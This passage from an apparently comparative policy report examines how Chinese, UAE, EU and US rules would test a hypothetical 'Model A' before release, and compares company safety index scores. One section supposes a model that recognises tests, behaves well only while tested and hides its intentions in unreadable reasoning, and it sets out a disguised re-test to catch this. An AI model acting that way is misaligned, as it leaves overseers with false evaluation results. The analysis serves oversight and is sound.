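The Chinese filing would probably miss the ability, because the national standard measures refusals and not hacking skill. China has people who could run a better test. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a government-affiliated research institute examined 15 code-writing models in 2025 and judged two to be high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could use a model to produce complete attack code. The CAC could ask for such a test during a filing, but no rule requires it to.

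China's commerce ministry might learn of the ability before the open release if the company registered the model as a tool for finding vulnerabilities. That depends on the company having run the test and reported the result honestly.

The UAE laboratory mostly tests whether attackers can get into an AI system. Its tests of agents might show Model A misusing a tool, but they could show this failure only if they included a realistic network to attack.

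The United States has come closer than China, the UAE or the EU to having a public body test for this ability before release, though companies take part by agreement. Carvao reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers but had not publicly announced any evaluations by early December.

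#### Behaving differently in a test

Harmful behaviour is hardest to detect when a model recognises tests and behaves well during them. Suppose Model A does something harmful in 5% of ordinary conversations but recognises 90% of test conversations and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 test conversations, testers would see about five failures instead of 50.

The best way to detect this is to run the test twice. If the second version were disguised well enough that the model recognised only 45% of the conversations as tests, there would be about 27 failures. An increase from five to 27 is too large to be chance, so the testers would have reason to distrust the first result.

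The EU process has the best chance of catching this, because the Code addresses models that deliberately do badly in tests and may require evaluators to see a model's written reasoning. The European Commission can also demand access to a model's internal workings if it carries out its own evaluation. The chance may still be poor, because a model can hide its intentions in reasoning that people can't follow, and nobody has a sure way to disguise a test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found only four provisions that name tests of whether people can stop or override a system, three in New South Wales and one in India.

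Chinese officials have the advantage of using ordinary accounts on the real service, but a long series of questions about banned subjects would still look like a test. Even if Model A didn't recognise the test, a 5% failure rate would still mean a score of 95% in the main test, which is a pass.

Monitoring after launch may work better than any test before it. China's non-binding emergency guidelines for generative AI recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of what users type and what the model produces. The UAE laboratory's software can also keep testing a system after launch, but its standard attacks may be easy to recognise. Emirati ethics documents reject AI that autonomously deceives people, but they don't provide a test for it. Once somebody downloads the weights, the company can't monitor how they use the model, so it should be especially cautious about an open release if its two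 sets of test results disagree.

### What company safety grades reveal

One way to judge the laws would be to compare the companies they cover. The summer edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine leading developers. The top grade was worth 4.3 points. A panel of seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, whistleblower protection and records of real harm.

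| Company | Score | Answered the institute's survey? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No |

The last three failed. Mistral, the only European company, scored lowest, which the institute calls "European dissonance" because the EU is a leader in regulation. These results don't necessarily mean that the AI Act doesn't work or that China's rules are little better.

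The grades can't support that conclusion. The AI Act covers models sold in Europe, wherever their developers are based, so it applies to Anthropic as well as to Mistral. Z.ai and DeepSeek both work under Chinese rules, yet one scored nearly twice as high as the other. Differences between companies under the same law must come mostly from something other than that law. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the AI Office could enforce the EU's rules and six months before DeepSeek published its risk policy.

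Secrecy affects the scores as well. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies that disclose more may well be safer, but a company could also lose marks because it showed its work only to a regulator. Mistral signed the Code, and the AI Office might hold a framework that Mistral has not published. It is also uncertain whether Mistral has a systemic-risk model, because outside estimates put its training compute below 10^26 FLOP and the EU's threshold is 10^25.

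The index's detailed findings are more useful than its ranking. The panel found that no company had run a human uplift trial, one of the test methods listed in the Code, on the flagship model it was graded on. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after the company had been using the model widely internally for some time. These weaknesses are in work that the EU now supervises, so later editions could show whether companies improve once the AI Office starts asking questions. The index includes no company from the UAE.

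### Where comparative studies disagree

Legal scholars differ on how strict China is. *EADC* (2026), which tests language models against Chinese and European rules, describes the EU as strict and China as "inclusive and prudent". *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) instead calls China's approach a "state-controlled paradigm" and the EU's precautionary. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) describes the Chinese system as a mandatory check before market entry that can prevent a launch if its requirements aren't met. It adds that several local governments link subsidies to successful registration, so companies may also have a financial reason to register.

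Model A's schedule suggests that these descriptions fit different stages. China is fairly permissive about training the model and publishing its weights, which the company can do without a filing, but strict about offering the chatbot to the Chinese public, which the company can't do without satisfying the CAC. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) recommends that anyone scoring China name the service and the provision they mean, rather than refer to Chinese AI regulation in general. Much of the disagreement would disappear if more authors did this.

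The UAE receives less attention. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025) found active regulators but fragmented efforts, and called the country's AI regulation "still primitive". The paper predates the national laboratory and the law on federal bodies, but its criticism is still mostly fair for private developers, since neither requires them to test a model before release.

Another dispute is whether meeting the EU's rules makes a model safer elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* sets out both sides. Christoph argued in 2026 that a company can sell the same model everywhere but provide the full European paperwork only to European customers. This costs little because the expensive part is building the model. The most advanced models may be an exception if the EU's rules require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that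 the Code's safety measures apply to the model, so adapting it for each market would cost more than following the Code worldwide.

For Model A, Iradukunda's argument is stronger where the company reduces a danger by retraining, because everyone then gets the safer model. Christoph's is stronger where the company relies on filters, which it could switch on for users in France and leave off for users in Dubai. Chinese rules can also affect people abroad. The national standard's main test applies to the model's direct output, so the company can't pass with a filter alone. Unless it pays for a separate Chinese version, users in Europe will get a model trained to avoid subjects banned in China.

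Scholars also differ over how far the systems are converging. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports signs of a global consensus on written safety policies with capability thresholds, and recommends that China make such policies compulsory. CSIS compared the EU with American states and found that they agree on how to govern advanced models but not on which models and harms to cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* gives a more sceptical assessment, finding that only 22% of the provisions it studied were in binding law.

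DeepSeek's new policy and MiniMax's disclosures are evidence that companies are converging, but these practices are recent. An earlier Concordia AI survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations. The laws still differ much more than the companies' policies. Model A's developer could run the same severe-risk tests as an American competitor, but of the three authorities, only the AI Office would have a clear legal right to see the results.
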